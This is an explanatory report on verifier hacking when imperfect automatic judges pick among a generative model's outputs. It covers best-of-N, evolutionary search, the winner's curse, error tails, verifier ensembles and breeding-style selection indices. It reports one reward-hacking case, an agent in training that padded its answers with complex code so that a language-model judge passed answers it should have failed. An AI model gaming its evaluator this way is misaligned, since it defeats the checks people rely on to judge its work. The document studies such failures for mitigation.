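# Verifier hacking and trade-offs when several imperfect judges select a model's outputs

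## Choosing the best of several generated outputs

Test-time selection is a way to get better output from a generative model without changing the model. A program generates several candidates for the same prompt, an automatic scorer called a verifier rates each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest rating. The verifier may be a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer), a measure of similarity between text and image, or a general-purpose model acting as judge. The method is a form of inference-time scaling, which means using extra computation to produce an output instead of to train the model. All verifiers make mistakes, and most measure only some of the qualities that users care about, so the highest-rated candidate may not be the best.

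One prompt might ask for a short clip with sound, showing a still view through a window while an owl hoots rhythmically outside. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (Jung, Rho and colleagues, 2026) used such a prompt with JavisDiT, a model that generates picture and sound together, and sampled five candidates per prompt. The clips and scores below are fictitious, though clip C copies a fault from one of the paper's outputs.

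| Clip | Content | Match of text and picture | Synchronisation | Picture quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Window view; steady hiss, no owl | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| B | Window view; clear, regular hoots | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Window view with a stray bird's wing in it; hiss | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| D | Close-up of an owl, beak moving with each hoot; hardly any window | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| E | Beautifully lit window; songbirds instead of an owl | 5 | 3 | 9 |

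A verifier that compares only the text with the picture ranks C first, because the prompt contains the word "owl" and the frame contains something that looks like an owl. A verifier that checks synchronisation, or how well the sound and picture match in time, picks D, and one that checks picture quality picks E. Most people would want B, which doesn't have the top score in any column. B has the highest total, 19 against 18 for D, but adding the columns makes sense only if a point means the same in each, and real verifiers use very different scales.

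### From noise to output

The candidates differ because a diffusion model starts each output from different random noise. During training, a program takes a real clip x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t grows, so x_t goes from an almost clean clip to almost pure noise. A network takes x_t, t and the text prompt as input and learns to predict the noise in x_t. To generate a clip, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats until a clip remains. JavisDiT is a flow-matching model, a closely related type, and takes 30 such steps.

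The starting noise determines details the prompt leaves open, such as where the window sits, what the light is like and when the owl starts. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the network is deterministic, so each noise sample leads to one fixed output. Some sampling methods add fresh noise at every step, so the output also depends on those later draws. Either way, choosing among outputs means choosing among noise samples, and some lead to better outputs than others.

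### Two ways to spend the extra computation

Naive sampling, the baseline, draws one noise sample, generates one output from it and accepts the result. Best-of-N draws N independent noise samples, generates an output from each, scores the outputs only once, at the end, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With JavisDiT and N = 5, the network runs 150 times instead of 30. Jung and colleagues measured about 258 seconds per prompt on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 50 for naive sampling.

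Best-of-N learns nothing from the candidates it discards. Evolutionary search tries to, by looking for further candidates near the good ones. The method that concerns us is EvoSearch, which He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, built on the observation that neighbouring noises tend to give outputs of similar quality. It works in rounds:

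1. Generate a population of outputs in full and score them.
2. Keep the few highest-scoring ones, the elites, as they are.
3. Fill the remaining places by tournament: pick some members of the population at random, take the best of them as a parent, and repeat.
4. Mutate each parent's noise slightly, generate again and score again.

For the starting noise the mutation is

x_child = √(1 − β²) · x_parent + β · ε

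where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β sets the size of the change. The square root keeps the total variance at 1, so that the child is still the kind of noise the model expects. With β = 0.2, the value in the audio-video experiments, the child keeps 98% of the parent's noise vector and adds a fifth of a new one. Later rounds mutate half-finished outputs instead. They add noise to a stored intermediate state and continue from there, which saves the cost of the earlier steps.

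On JavisDiT, EvoSearch first generates five complete clips, which takes 150 network runs. A second round from mutated starting noise takes another 150, and a third round that resumes after step 10 takes 5 × 20 = 100. The total is 400 runs, or about 691 seconds. This is more than two and a half times the computation of best-of-5, which may explain part of EvoSearch's advantage when it does better.

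Counting network runs also leaves out the time the verifier takes, which can be substantial. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for text-to-image models under equal running time and found that plain best-of-N matched or beat several searches that call the verifier on unfinished images. The comparison did not include EvoSearch, so the result is a reason for caution about EvoSearch but does not settle whether best-of-N would match or beat it.

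### What the search is aiming at

Both procedures approximate the same ideal. One would like outputs that score well but still look like something the model would make, and the usual way to write this down is a target distribution:

p*(x|s) ∝ p(x|s) · exp(λV(x,s))

Here s is the prompt, x is a possible output, and p(x|s) is the probability that the unaltered model produces x given s. V(x,s) is the verifier's score for x given s, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much that score counts. p*(x|s) is the probability of x under selection. ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by a constant is still necessary to make the probabilities add up to 1.

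Suppose the model is equally likely to produce clips A and C, and A scores 6 for text and picture while C scores 8. With λ = 1, the formula makes C more likely than A by a factor of e², about 7.4. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e, about 2.7. At λ = 0 the score has no effect, which leaves naive sampling. As λ grows, the distribution concentrates on the clips with the highest score.

He and colleagues derive the exponential by starting from the distribution that maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is the formula above with λ = 1/α. Nobody can sample from it directly, because computing the constant requires a sum over every possible output. Best-of-N is a crude substitute in which N plays roughly the role of λ, since increasing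 either one favours high-scoring outputs more strongly.

The formula uses V in place of quality, and the mathematics holds even if V is wrong. The score multiplies p(x|s), so an output the model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

### Verifier hacking

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that a model finds ways to collect reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ma and colleagues applied the idea to diffusion search in January 2025 and coined the term verifier hacking. When they selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised the requested object, the images became more recognisable but also more alike, because the classifier scores one image at a time and cannot measure variety. They describe this as the search overfitting to the verifier's bias.

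In this report, verifier hacking means selection that raises a verifier's score through its errors or biases rather than through the quality it should measure. Papers often use the term more loosely. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates it with selection for beauty that favors images missing details of the prompt, and selection for prompt agreement that favors less attractive images. Jung and colleagues define it as exploiting a verifier's blind spots, meaning qualities or defects that don't affect its score, and apply the term to large gains on one objective that come with small gains on the others. These looser uses can include cases where the verifier's scores are correct.

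The mildest problem is neglect, where a quality that the verifier does not measure fails to improve. For example, if a verifier scores only a video's picture, and picture quality is unrelated to soundtrack quality, selection improves the picture but makes the soundtrack no better or worse on average than naive sampling would.

A trade-off is worse because the unmeasured quality declines. This happens when candidates that do well on one objective tend to do badly on another. The verifier correctly scores Clip D as the best synchronised of the five, but the clip is a close-up that leaves out the window. The loss comes from the pool of candidates, so it would occur even with a flawless synchronisation verifier.

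Strictly speaking, verifier hacking requires the judge to make an error. The wing helped Clip C get the top score for agreement between text and picture, yet it made the picture match the prompt less well, since the prompt asked for an owl one can hear and a view through a window. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a starker case from a training experiment, in which an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that served as judge, which then passed answers it should have failed. Adding a style check stopped this.

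The verifier's score rises in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The record of answers and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that sees only this record will raise the alarm equally often in both cases. The proposition concerns training, but the argument requires only that the verifier's feedback be the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, which is equally true when selecting outputs from a fixed model.

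What one needs is a held-out measure, a measure of quality that played no part in the selection, and it matters a good deal which quality it measures. Rawal and colleagues insist on this separation between the verifier that selects and the metric that reports, on the grounds that using one model for both invites overfitting to it. Against naive sampling, one would expect to see the following:

| Outcome | Verifier's score | Independent measure of the same quality | Measure of a different quality |
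| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect | Rises | Rises | Stays about level |
| Trade-off | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Hacking proper | Rises | Lags behind, stays level or falls | May do anything |

A fall in some other quality is therefore weak evidence of verifier hacking itself. Detecting hacking requires measuring the same quality again by other means, such as asking people whether the picture in clip C fits the prompt. Neglect and trade-offs can also be distinguished by scoring a large batch of unselected candidates on both qualities and checking whether the scores are unrelated or negatively correlated. Real cases will often be mixtures, in which a high score partly reflects real quality and partly reflects the judge's error.

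Under this distinction, the case that gave verifier hacking its name looks more like a trade-off. The images became more recognisable according to a separate classifier, but less varied. Variety is a property of a whole set of images, and the verifier was not meant to measure it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines hacking as occurring when there is a threshold of selection strength (for best-of-N, a number of candidates) beyond which true quality declines while the average score keeps rising. This definition is exact, but it treats true quality as a single number and does not distinguish between causes of the decline. It therefore includes a trade-off severe enough to lower overall quality, but excludes cases where the score rises through error and quality stays the same.

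### Why selecting is milder than training

Developers can also train the model on a verifier's score, adjusting its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more common. A faulty score can do far more damage this way than when it is only used to select outputs. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which long fine-tuning on a score for beauty, or for agreement with the prompt, made an image model produce only one kind of high-scoring picture. Their own search did not change the weights, and the selected images stayed within what the model had learned to produce and did only slightly worse on the objective that the verifier ignored.

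Suppose that one clip in a hundred contains a stray wing. Even if the verifier gives wings the highest possible score, best-of-5 can return such a clip only when at least one of the five draws contains a wing, which happens in slightly under 5% of cases. In general, an output that the model produces with probability q reaches the user with probability at most N × q. Training has no such limit, because each update makes the favoured fault a little more common and the next update starts from there. A fault that was once rare can become the normal output, and the agent that buried its judge in code learned to do so through training.

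The ceiling applies to good outputs too. If only one clip in a hundred has proper hoots, best-of-5 will find one less than 5% of the time, even with a perfect verifier. The ceiling also doesn't make selection safe at every N. With N = 500, the wing that appears in one clip in a hundred is almost certain to be in the pool.

Evolutionary search weakens the guarantee somewhat. Naive sampling could have drawn any mutated starting noise, so the model could have produced the resulting clip. But the search moves step by step towards high scores and can reach outputs that independent draws would hardly ever produce, so the bound of N × q no longer holds. Mutating a half-finished output departs further from naive sampling, because it adds noise to a state from which the model was about to remove some. In fact, He and colleagues advertise EvoSearch as exploring beyond the pre-trained model's distribution,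 which is useful if the verifier scores those outputs accurately but risky otherwise.

Some methods go further than selection and push an unfinished output in whichever direction raises the verifier's score fastest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* that naive versions of this can produce adversarial samples, which score well with the verifier but are unlike anything the model would normally generate, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

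## How selection exploits a verifier's errors

Best-of-N can return only outputs that the model would have produced anyway, but it tends to return ones whose scores are too high. The simplest case to study has a single true quality, so there are no trade-offs and any gap between score and quality is the verifier's mistake. Write a candidate's score as

r = q + e

where q is its true quality and e is the verifier's error, which is positive if the verifier overrates the candidate. Suppose the verifier is unbiased, so that e averages zero among candidates of any given quality, and that it makes its errors on different candidates independently. The winner's error is still positive on average.

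When a candidate's quality and its rivals' scores are fixed, it wins only if its error exceeds a threshold, which is the best rival score minus its own quality. Errors above a threshold are larger on average than errors in general, which average zero. This holds for every candidate, so the winner has a positive expected error unless errors never affect the choice. In the extreme case of ten equally good clips, the verifier picks the one it overrates most.

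Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

### How much of the gain is false

Suppose the score is the sum of quality q and error e, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so with N = 10 the winner's score averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18. Because q and e have the same distribution, each accounts for half of this average, so about 1.09 of the apparent gain is quality and the other 1.09 is error.

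| Candidates | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With other variances, the true share of the gain is

h² = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

and the false share is 1 − h². If the error has variance 4, only a fifth of the gain is real, and ten candidates improve quality by 0.69 while the score rises by 3.44. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split for systems that repeatedly keep whichever change to themselves measured best. It is the formula breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring.

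A pass mark produces the same bias even with only one candidate. If a change makes a system one unit worse and the measurement has standard normal noise, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. The paper calculates that in those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 units on average.

If the error is random noise, measuring the winner again gives an unbiased figure. Measuring again doesn't help when the verifier is a fixed network, because it gives the same clip the same score, with the same error, every time.

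### When more candidates stop helping

Overstated scores don't by themselves make selection worse. In the Gaussian example, a candidate's expected quality is half its score, so the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice and each extra candidate raises expected quality slightly. Adding candidates lowers expected quality only if, somewhere near the top of the score range, higher-scoring candidates are worse on average.

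Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let u be a candidate's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average true quality of candidates at that percentile. The average true quality of the winner is then

A(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

where N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's percentile. The formula was already in the work of Khalaf and colleagues. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, so a verifier that ranks candidates well on the whole can still select badly if it fails in the top 1%. Only the ranking matters, so stretching or compressing the scores changes nothing.

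The value of one more candidate is

A(N+1) − A(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1−u) dg(u)

The factor u^N is the chance that all N existing candidates lie below percentile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new candidate lies above it. A rise or fall in g at u counts only when both are true. If g never falls, A never falls either, and Gui and colleagues prove that A never has more turning points than g.

The function A can have more than one turning point, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim that it has at most one for any bounded true quality. Suppose quality is 0 in the lowest fifth of scores, 1 from there to the 70th percentile, 0.5 from there to the 99th, and 1 in the top hundredth. Average quality is then 0.66 for a single sample, 0.71 for best-of-2, 0.56 for best-of-10 and 0.82 for best-of-100. Someone who increased N until quality first fell would stop at 2 and miss the later rise.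 That stopping rule is safe if g has a single peak, but Gui and colleagues point out that averaging over easy and hard prompts can create several peaks.

### Rare large errors

Whether g falls at the top depends partly on how quickly large errors become rare. A bad clip needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high score. That score is strong evidence of quality if the larger error is much less likely than the smaller one, but almost no evidence if it is nearly as likely.

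Suppose half of all clips are good (q = 1) and half are bad (q = 0). A clip with score s has odds p(s−1)/p(s) of being good, where p is the probability density of the error. The table gives the resulting probability that the clip is good for three error distributions, each with scale parameter 1. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, and those of Student's t with three degrees of freedom are much heavier.

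| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for the case where quality has an upper limit and the verifier's error is independent of quality. With Gaussian errors, best-of-N approaches the highest possible quality, though very slowly. With Laplace errors, quality levels off, and further candidates waste effort. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the average of unselected outputs, so if some moderate N beats that average, there is a best N, and going beyond it lowers quality. In the example of good and bad clips, the best N is about 11 when errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and somewhat over 20 with five.

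These results build on theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) about a selector that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of accepted outputs returns to the unselected average if the error is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavy tails. If the error's tails instead shrink faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, but the plateau result does when quality is bounded.

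El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also argue that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors aren't heavy-tailed either. By their theorem, true quality shouldn't decline under optimisation if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models does reduce true quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors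 depend on quality.

### Errors that depend on quality

A verifier may score bad clips more erratically than good ones. For example, a reward model trained mostly on competent outputs may score broken ones unpredictably. Suppose again that half the clips are good and half bad, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 for good clips and 2 for bad ones. The verifier is unbiased for both kinds and scores the good clip higher in 67% of mixed pairs. But extreme scores come mostly from bad clips, because their scores vary more.

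| Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 36% |

Selection can be worse than naive sampling even when no error has a heavy tail and the verifier has no bias at any level of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian errors whose spread depends on quality, best-of-N converges on the quality level where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, selecting from enough candidates will do harm. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example, in which the verifier makes large errors only on outputs of middling quality, and the gain from selection vanishes as the number of candidates grows without bound but doesn't become a loss.

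A test with a limited number of candidates, N, can't rule out a decline in quality at larger N. Rare defects in the scores matter more as N grows. A defect confined to the top ten-thousandth of scores affects about 1% of choices at N = 100 but 63% at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any quality curve measured up to some N, there is another that is almost the same up to that point but later loses the whole benefit of selection. This is less worrying with only five candidates, as in the audio-video experiments.

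### Verifiers that only pass or fail

Many verifiers, such as a program's unit tests, only accept or reject. The usual method with these is to generate candidates until one passes. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct solution and 10% of incorrect ones. Of all attempts, 20% are correct and pass, while 8% are incorrect and pass, so about 71% of accepted solutions are correct. That figure is the same whether the first pass comes on the first attempt or the hundredth, so extra attempts make the user more likely to get a solution but don't make that solution more reliable.

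In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how a verifier's errors limit the gains from repeated attempts at programming tasks. They selected solutions with a benchmark's ordinary tests and judged the results with a much larger set. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests, so some of them couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

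When the researchers also penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. This is because tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false. For some weak models, the best number of attempts was zero when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one.

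### Several verifiers of the same quality

If one verifier makes mistakes, a natural remedy is to average several. Suppose J verifiers all try to measure the same quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score from verifier j as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

Here b_j is an offset shared by all candidates for a given prompt, such as a tendency to mark all night scenes down, so it doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. The error e_j varies between candidates, so it can change the choice. As with the columns of the clip table, averaging requires scores on a common scale.

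Suppose each error has variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two verifiers. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J−1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error ē:

Var(ē) = (1/J²) · (Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²) = σ² · (1/J + ((J−1)/J) · ρ)

If ρ = 0, this is σ²/J, so four verifiers cut the variance to a quarter. If ρ = 1, all the verifiers make the same error and averaging achieves nothing. In between, the panel is as good as a smaller number of verifiers with uncorrelated errors:

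J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

Four verifiers with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent verifiers. Eight are equivalent to about 1.8, and adding more never raises the effective number (J_eff) above 2, because J_eff approaches 1/ρ as the number of verifiers (J) grows. Verifiers often share errors because they come from similar training data, architectures or human preferences. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for panels of four real reward models.

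In the Gaussian example with ten candidates, where quality and each verifier's error have variance 1, averaging has the following effect:

| Panel | Variance of mean error | Rise in quality | Rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verifier | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Four, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.34 |

Four verifiers with uncorrelated errors do better than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the false part of the gain more than it increases the true part. Replacing one verifier with four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the false part by 0.34 but raises the true part by only 0.12. A perfect verifier would achieve a true gain of 1.54, and even one quite noisy verifier achieves most of that.

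### A limit on the damage

Afrin and Shihab also bound how badly selection can go wrong. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For the mean error ē of a candidate, the condition is that

E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ

where v plays the role of the variance. With K candidates (their symbol for N), natural logarithms and b̄ as the average offset, the bounds are

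expected overstatement ≤ b̄ + √(2v · log K)

expected lost quality ≤ 2 · √(2v · log K)

Overstatement is the winner's score minus its true quality. Lost quality is the highest true quality in the pool minus the winner's true quality.

The first bound holds because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool. The exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all K candidates, so its average is at most K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound produces the square root. The second bound holds because the winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its quality falls short by at most the difference between their errors. That difference is at most the largest error in the pool minus the smallest, and bounding both produces the factor of 2.

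The bounds grow slowly with the number of candidates, K. Going from 10 to 100 candidates doubles log K, which multiplies the bounds by only 1.41. Halving the bounds requires four times as many effective verifiers. The bounds are also loose. For four verifiers with ρ = 0.5 and ten candidates, they allow an overstatement of 1.70 and a loss of 3.39, but the true values in the Gaussian example are 0.75 and 0.33. Afrin and Shihab show that √(log K) is the right rate for the largest error when errors are independent and Gaussian, but they don't claim this for lost quality in general.

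The assumption rules out Laplace and heavy-tailed errors, but it doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. The verifier that was erratic about bad clips satisfies it with v = 4, yet selection with that verifier did worse than naive sampling. The theorem limits how far the winner falls short of the best candidate, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner beats a random one.

A version of the theorem covers searches that use earlier scores to decide what to generate next, provided the verifier's error on each new candidate still averages zero given everything that came before. This condition is hard for evolutionary search to meet. If the verifier overrates a clip because of a stray wing, slightly mutated versions will often have the wing too, so their errors will be positive on average.

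### Why agreement is no guarantee

Using these formulas requires knowing the errors, and the verifiers' scores don't reveal them. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. Take any quantity h that varies between candidates and averages zero. Add h to the true quality of each candidate and subtract it from every verifier's error:

r_j = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h)

If the candidates' true quality changes and the error that all the verifiers share changes by the opposite amount, every score stays the same. No calculation that uses only the scores can detect these changes, however many candidates or verifiers there are.

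In the Gaussian example, the same gain in score can come with different gains in quality. In one world, quality has variance 1, and four verifiers have errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. In another, quality has variance 1.5, and the four verifiers' errors are independent with variance 0.5. In both worlds, each verifier's scores have variance 2, and any two verifiers' scores have correlation 0.75. Selecting the candidate with the highest average score out of ten raises that average by 1.96 in both worlds, but it raises true quality by 1.21 in the first and 1.81 in the second.

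One might hope that disagreement between verifiers would give a warning. Measure it as the average squared distance between each verifier's score and the panel's mean. If the verifiers have the same offsets, its expected value is

E[D] = σ² · ((J−1)/J) · (1−ρ)

Adding this to Var(ē) gives σ². Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. For example, if four verifiers all mistake the wing in clip C for the owl in the prompt, they will agree closely on a score that is too high. Verifiers with large but unrelated errors will disagree widely, even though their average may be quite accurate.

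### What an outside measure adds

A held-out measure from outside the panel, such as human ratings or an exact test, can be subtracted from each verifier's score to estimate that verifier's error. But outside measures have errors too, and any noise in the measure enters every estimate, where it looks like an error that all the verifiers share. If the noise has variance τ² and is independent of the verifiers' errors, the estimated variance of their mean error is too high by τ².

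Suppose we check the panel of four with ρ = 0.5 against human ratings whose noise has variance 0.5. The estimated variance of the panel's mean error is then 1.125 instead of 0.625, and the panel appears to count as 1.33 verifiers instead of 1.6. But if the outside measure shares the panel's errors, the subtraction removes them and the panel looks better than it is.

Two outside measures can solve the first problem. Afrin and Shihab estimate the verifiers' errors once with each measure, then take the covariance between the two sets of estimates. If the two measures' own errors are independent of each other and of the verifiers' errors, the noise averages out and leaves the true covariances. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models are likely to share errors. The guarantee they derive from this method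 was too imprecise to be useful with 80 pairs of candidates, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

A more modest use of outside ratings is to choose N, the number of candidates the verifier selects from. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure for this called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of candidates with both verifier scores and true ratings, estimates quality at each score percentile, and finds the N at which further candidates stop helping. They also use it to set how strongly scores count in a softer form of selection, which picks among the N candidates at random but favors higher scores. Both uses require enough ratings near the top of the score range. In a sample of 1,000 rated candidates, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile, and at N = 64 those ten carry about half the weight in the quality estimate.

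## How the combining rule divides the gain among objectives

Averaging the scores of several verifiers that measure the same quality only reduces error. Verifiers that measure different qualities, such as agreement with the text and synchronisation, create a trade-off, because only one clip can be selected and the one that matches the text best is seldom the best synchronised. How much each quality improves depends on the combining rule, the formula that turns the verifiers' scores into one number.

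Suppose each candidate has a combined score R and some attribute y, which may be a single verifier's score, a held-out measure or a true quality. If y and R are jointly normal, the average of y among candidates with a given R lies on a straight line:

E[y | R] = mean(y) + (Cov(y,R) / Var(R)) · (R − mean(R))

Best-of-N looks only at R, so the winner's y is, on average, whatever this line gives for the winning R. That winning score lies c_N · sd(R) above the mean, where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Putting this into the line gives

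expected gain in y = c_N · Cov(y,R) / sd(R)

The gain in y, measured in standard deviations of y, is c_N times the correlation between y and R, where c_N is 1.163 for five candidates. No attribute can therefore gain more than c_N of its own standard deviations, and an attribute that correlates negatively with R decreases.

Plant and animal breeders have used this formula for decades. They measure several traits, combine them into a weighted sum called a selection index, and breed from the individuals with the highest totals. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, define the expected gain in each trait as the trait's conditional expectation given the index, also assuming joint normality. *Selection index for genetic improvement of beef performance in Huaxi cattle* gives the result as (i/σ_I) · Cov(G_j, I),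 where G_j is an animal's genetic value for trait j, I is the index and σ_I is its standard deviation. The factor i, the standardised selection differential, is how far the selected animals' average index lies above the whole herd's, in units of σ_I. When a program keeps one candidate out of N, i averages c_N. Breeders need the genetic value because only that passes to the offspring, but the user of a generative model receives the selected clip itself, so y can be any property of the clip.

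The formula describes best-of-N. It doesn't directly apply to the later rounds of evolutionary search, where the candidates are no longer independent. It also fails wherever the straight line fails, which can happen among the very highest scores when errors are large or depend on quality.

### Dividing the gain

If there are five candidates and every score has a standard deviation of 1, selecting by one verifier's score raises that score by 1.163 on average and leaves an uncorrelated score unchanged. If the program selects by the sum of two uncorrelated scores, the sum has a standard deviation of √2, so each score gains 1.163/√2 ≈ 0.82, which is 71% of what it would have gained alone. With K uncorrelated scores, this share is 1/√K, so four scores gain 0.58 each.

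Changing the weights on two uncorrelated scores moves their gains, g₁ and g₂, along the circle g₁² + g₂² = 1.163². The circle is nearly flat where g₁ is largest, so a small weight on the second score lowers g₁ only slightly. Weights of 4 and 1 give gains of 1.13 and 0.28, so the first score loses 3% of its maximum gain while the second gets nearly a quarter of its own maximum.

The gain in each score also depends on the correlation between the scores. Two scores with correlation ρ and equal weights each gain 1.163 · √((1+ρ)/2), which is 1.01 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.58 for ρ = −0.5. When ρ = −0.5, selecting by one score alone would lower the other by 0.58. Breeders face this problem constantly, and the Armidale Animal Breeding Summer Course's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2005) advises them to consider how selecting for one trait will affect others correlated with it.

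One remedy in the breeding literature is a constrained index, which weights traits so that particular ones change by fixed amounts, possibly zero. Suppose ρ = −0.5 and the program selects on the first score plus half the second. The covariance of the second score with this total is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the second score stays level on average. The first still gains 1.01, which is 13% less than it would gain if the program selected on the first score alone and let the second fall. A developer can work out the weight from a batch of unselected candidates.

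### Redundancy as hidden weighting

Now let the program add one text score and three audio scores. Each audio score has correlation 0.8 with the other two and none with the text score. The variance of the total is

1 + 3 + 6 · 0.8 = 8.8

so its standard deviation is 2.97. The text score has covariance 1 with the total and gains 1.163/2.97 ≈ 0.39. Each audio score has covariance 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and gains 1.02. All four weights are equal, yet sound improves more than two and a half times as much as agreement with the text, because three verifiers measure nearly the same thing and their votes add up.

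*Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* gives the formula: the gain in one trait is proportional to a sum over all traits in the index, where each trait's weight is multiplied by its covariance with the first trait. A score therefore gains from weight placed on any other score that is positively correlated with it. Jung and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when they combined one verifier of text and video with three that involve sound, and the improvement was skewed towards sound. They also suggest that redundant verifiers act as noise in the optimisation, but the formula produces a skew without any noise.

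Dividing the three audio weights by three overcorrects slightly. The text score then gains 0.85 and each audio score 0.74, because the average of three imperfectly correlated scores varies less than one score does. The exact correction starts from the gains one wants. Let C be the matrix of correlations among the standardised scores and b the vector of weights. The gains are proportional to C·b, so to obtain gains in the proportions d, one sets

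b = C⁻¹ · d

*Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* uses this rule, known as the Pesek–Baker index, for three traits of unequal importance. In the audio example, equal desired gains require a weight of 1 on the text score and 1/2.6 ≈ 0.38 on each of the three audio scores, and all four scores then gain 0.79. Adding a fourth audio verifier would change the weights but barely affect the gains.

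### Differences in scale

Verifiers' scores seldom have the same spread. If the text score has a standard deviation of 10 and the synchronisation score has one of 1, their plain sum has a standard deviation of √101 ≈ 10.05. Measured in each score's own standard deviations, text gains 1.16, almost as much as if the program ignored synchronisation, while synchronisation gains only 0.12. A verifier's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation, so it can't be judged from the weight alone.

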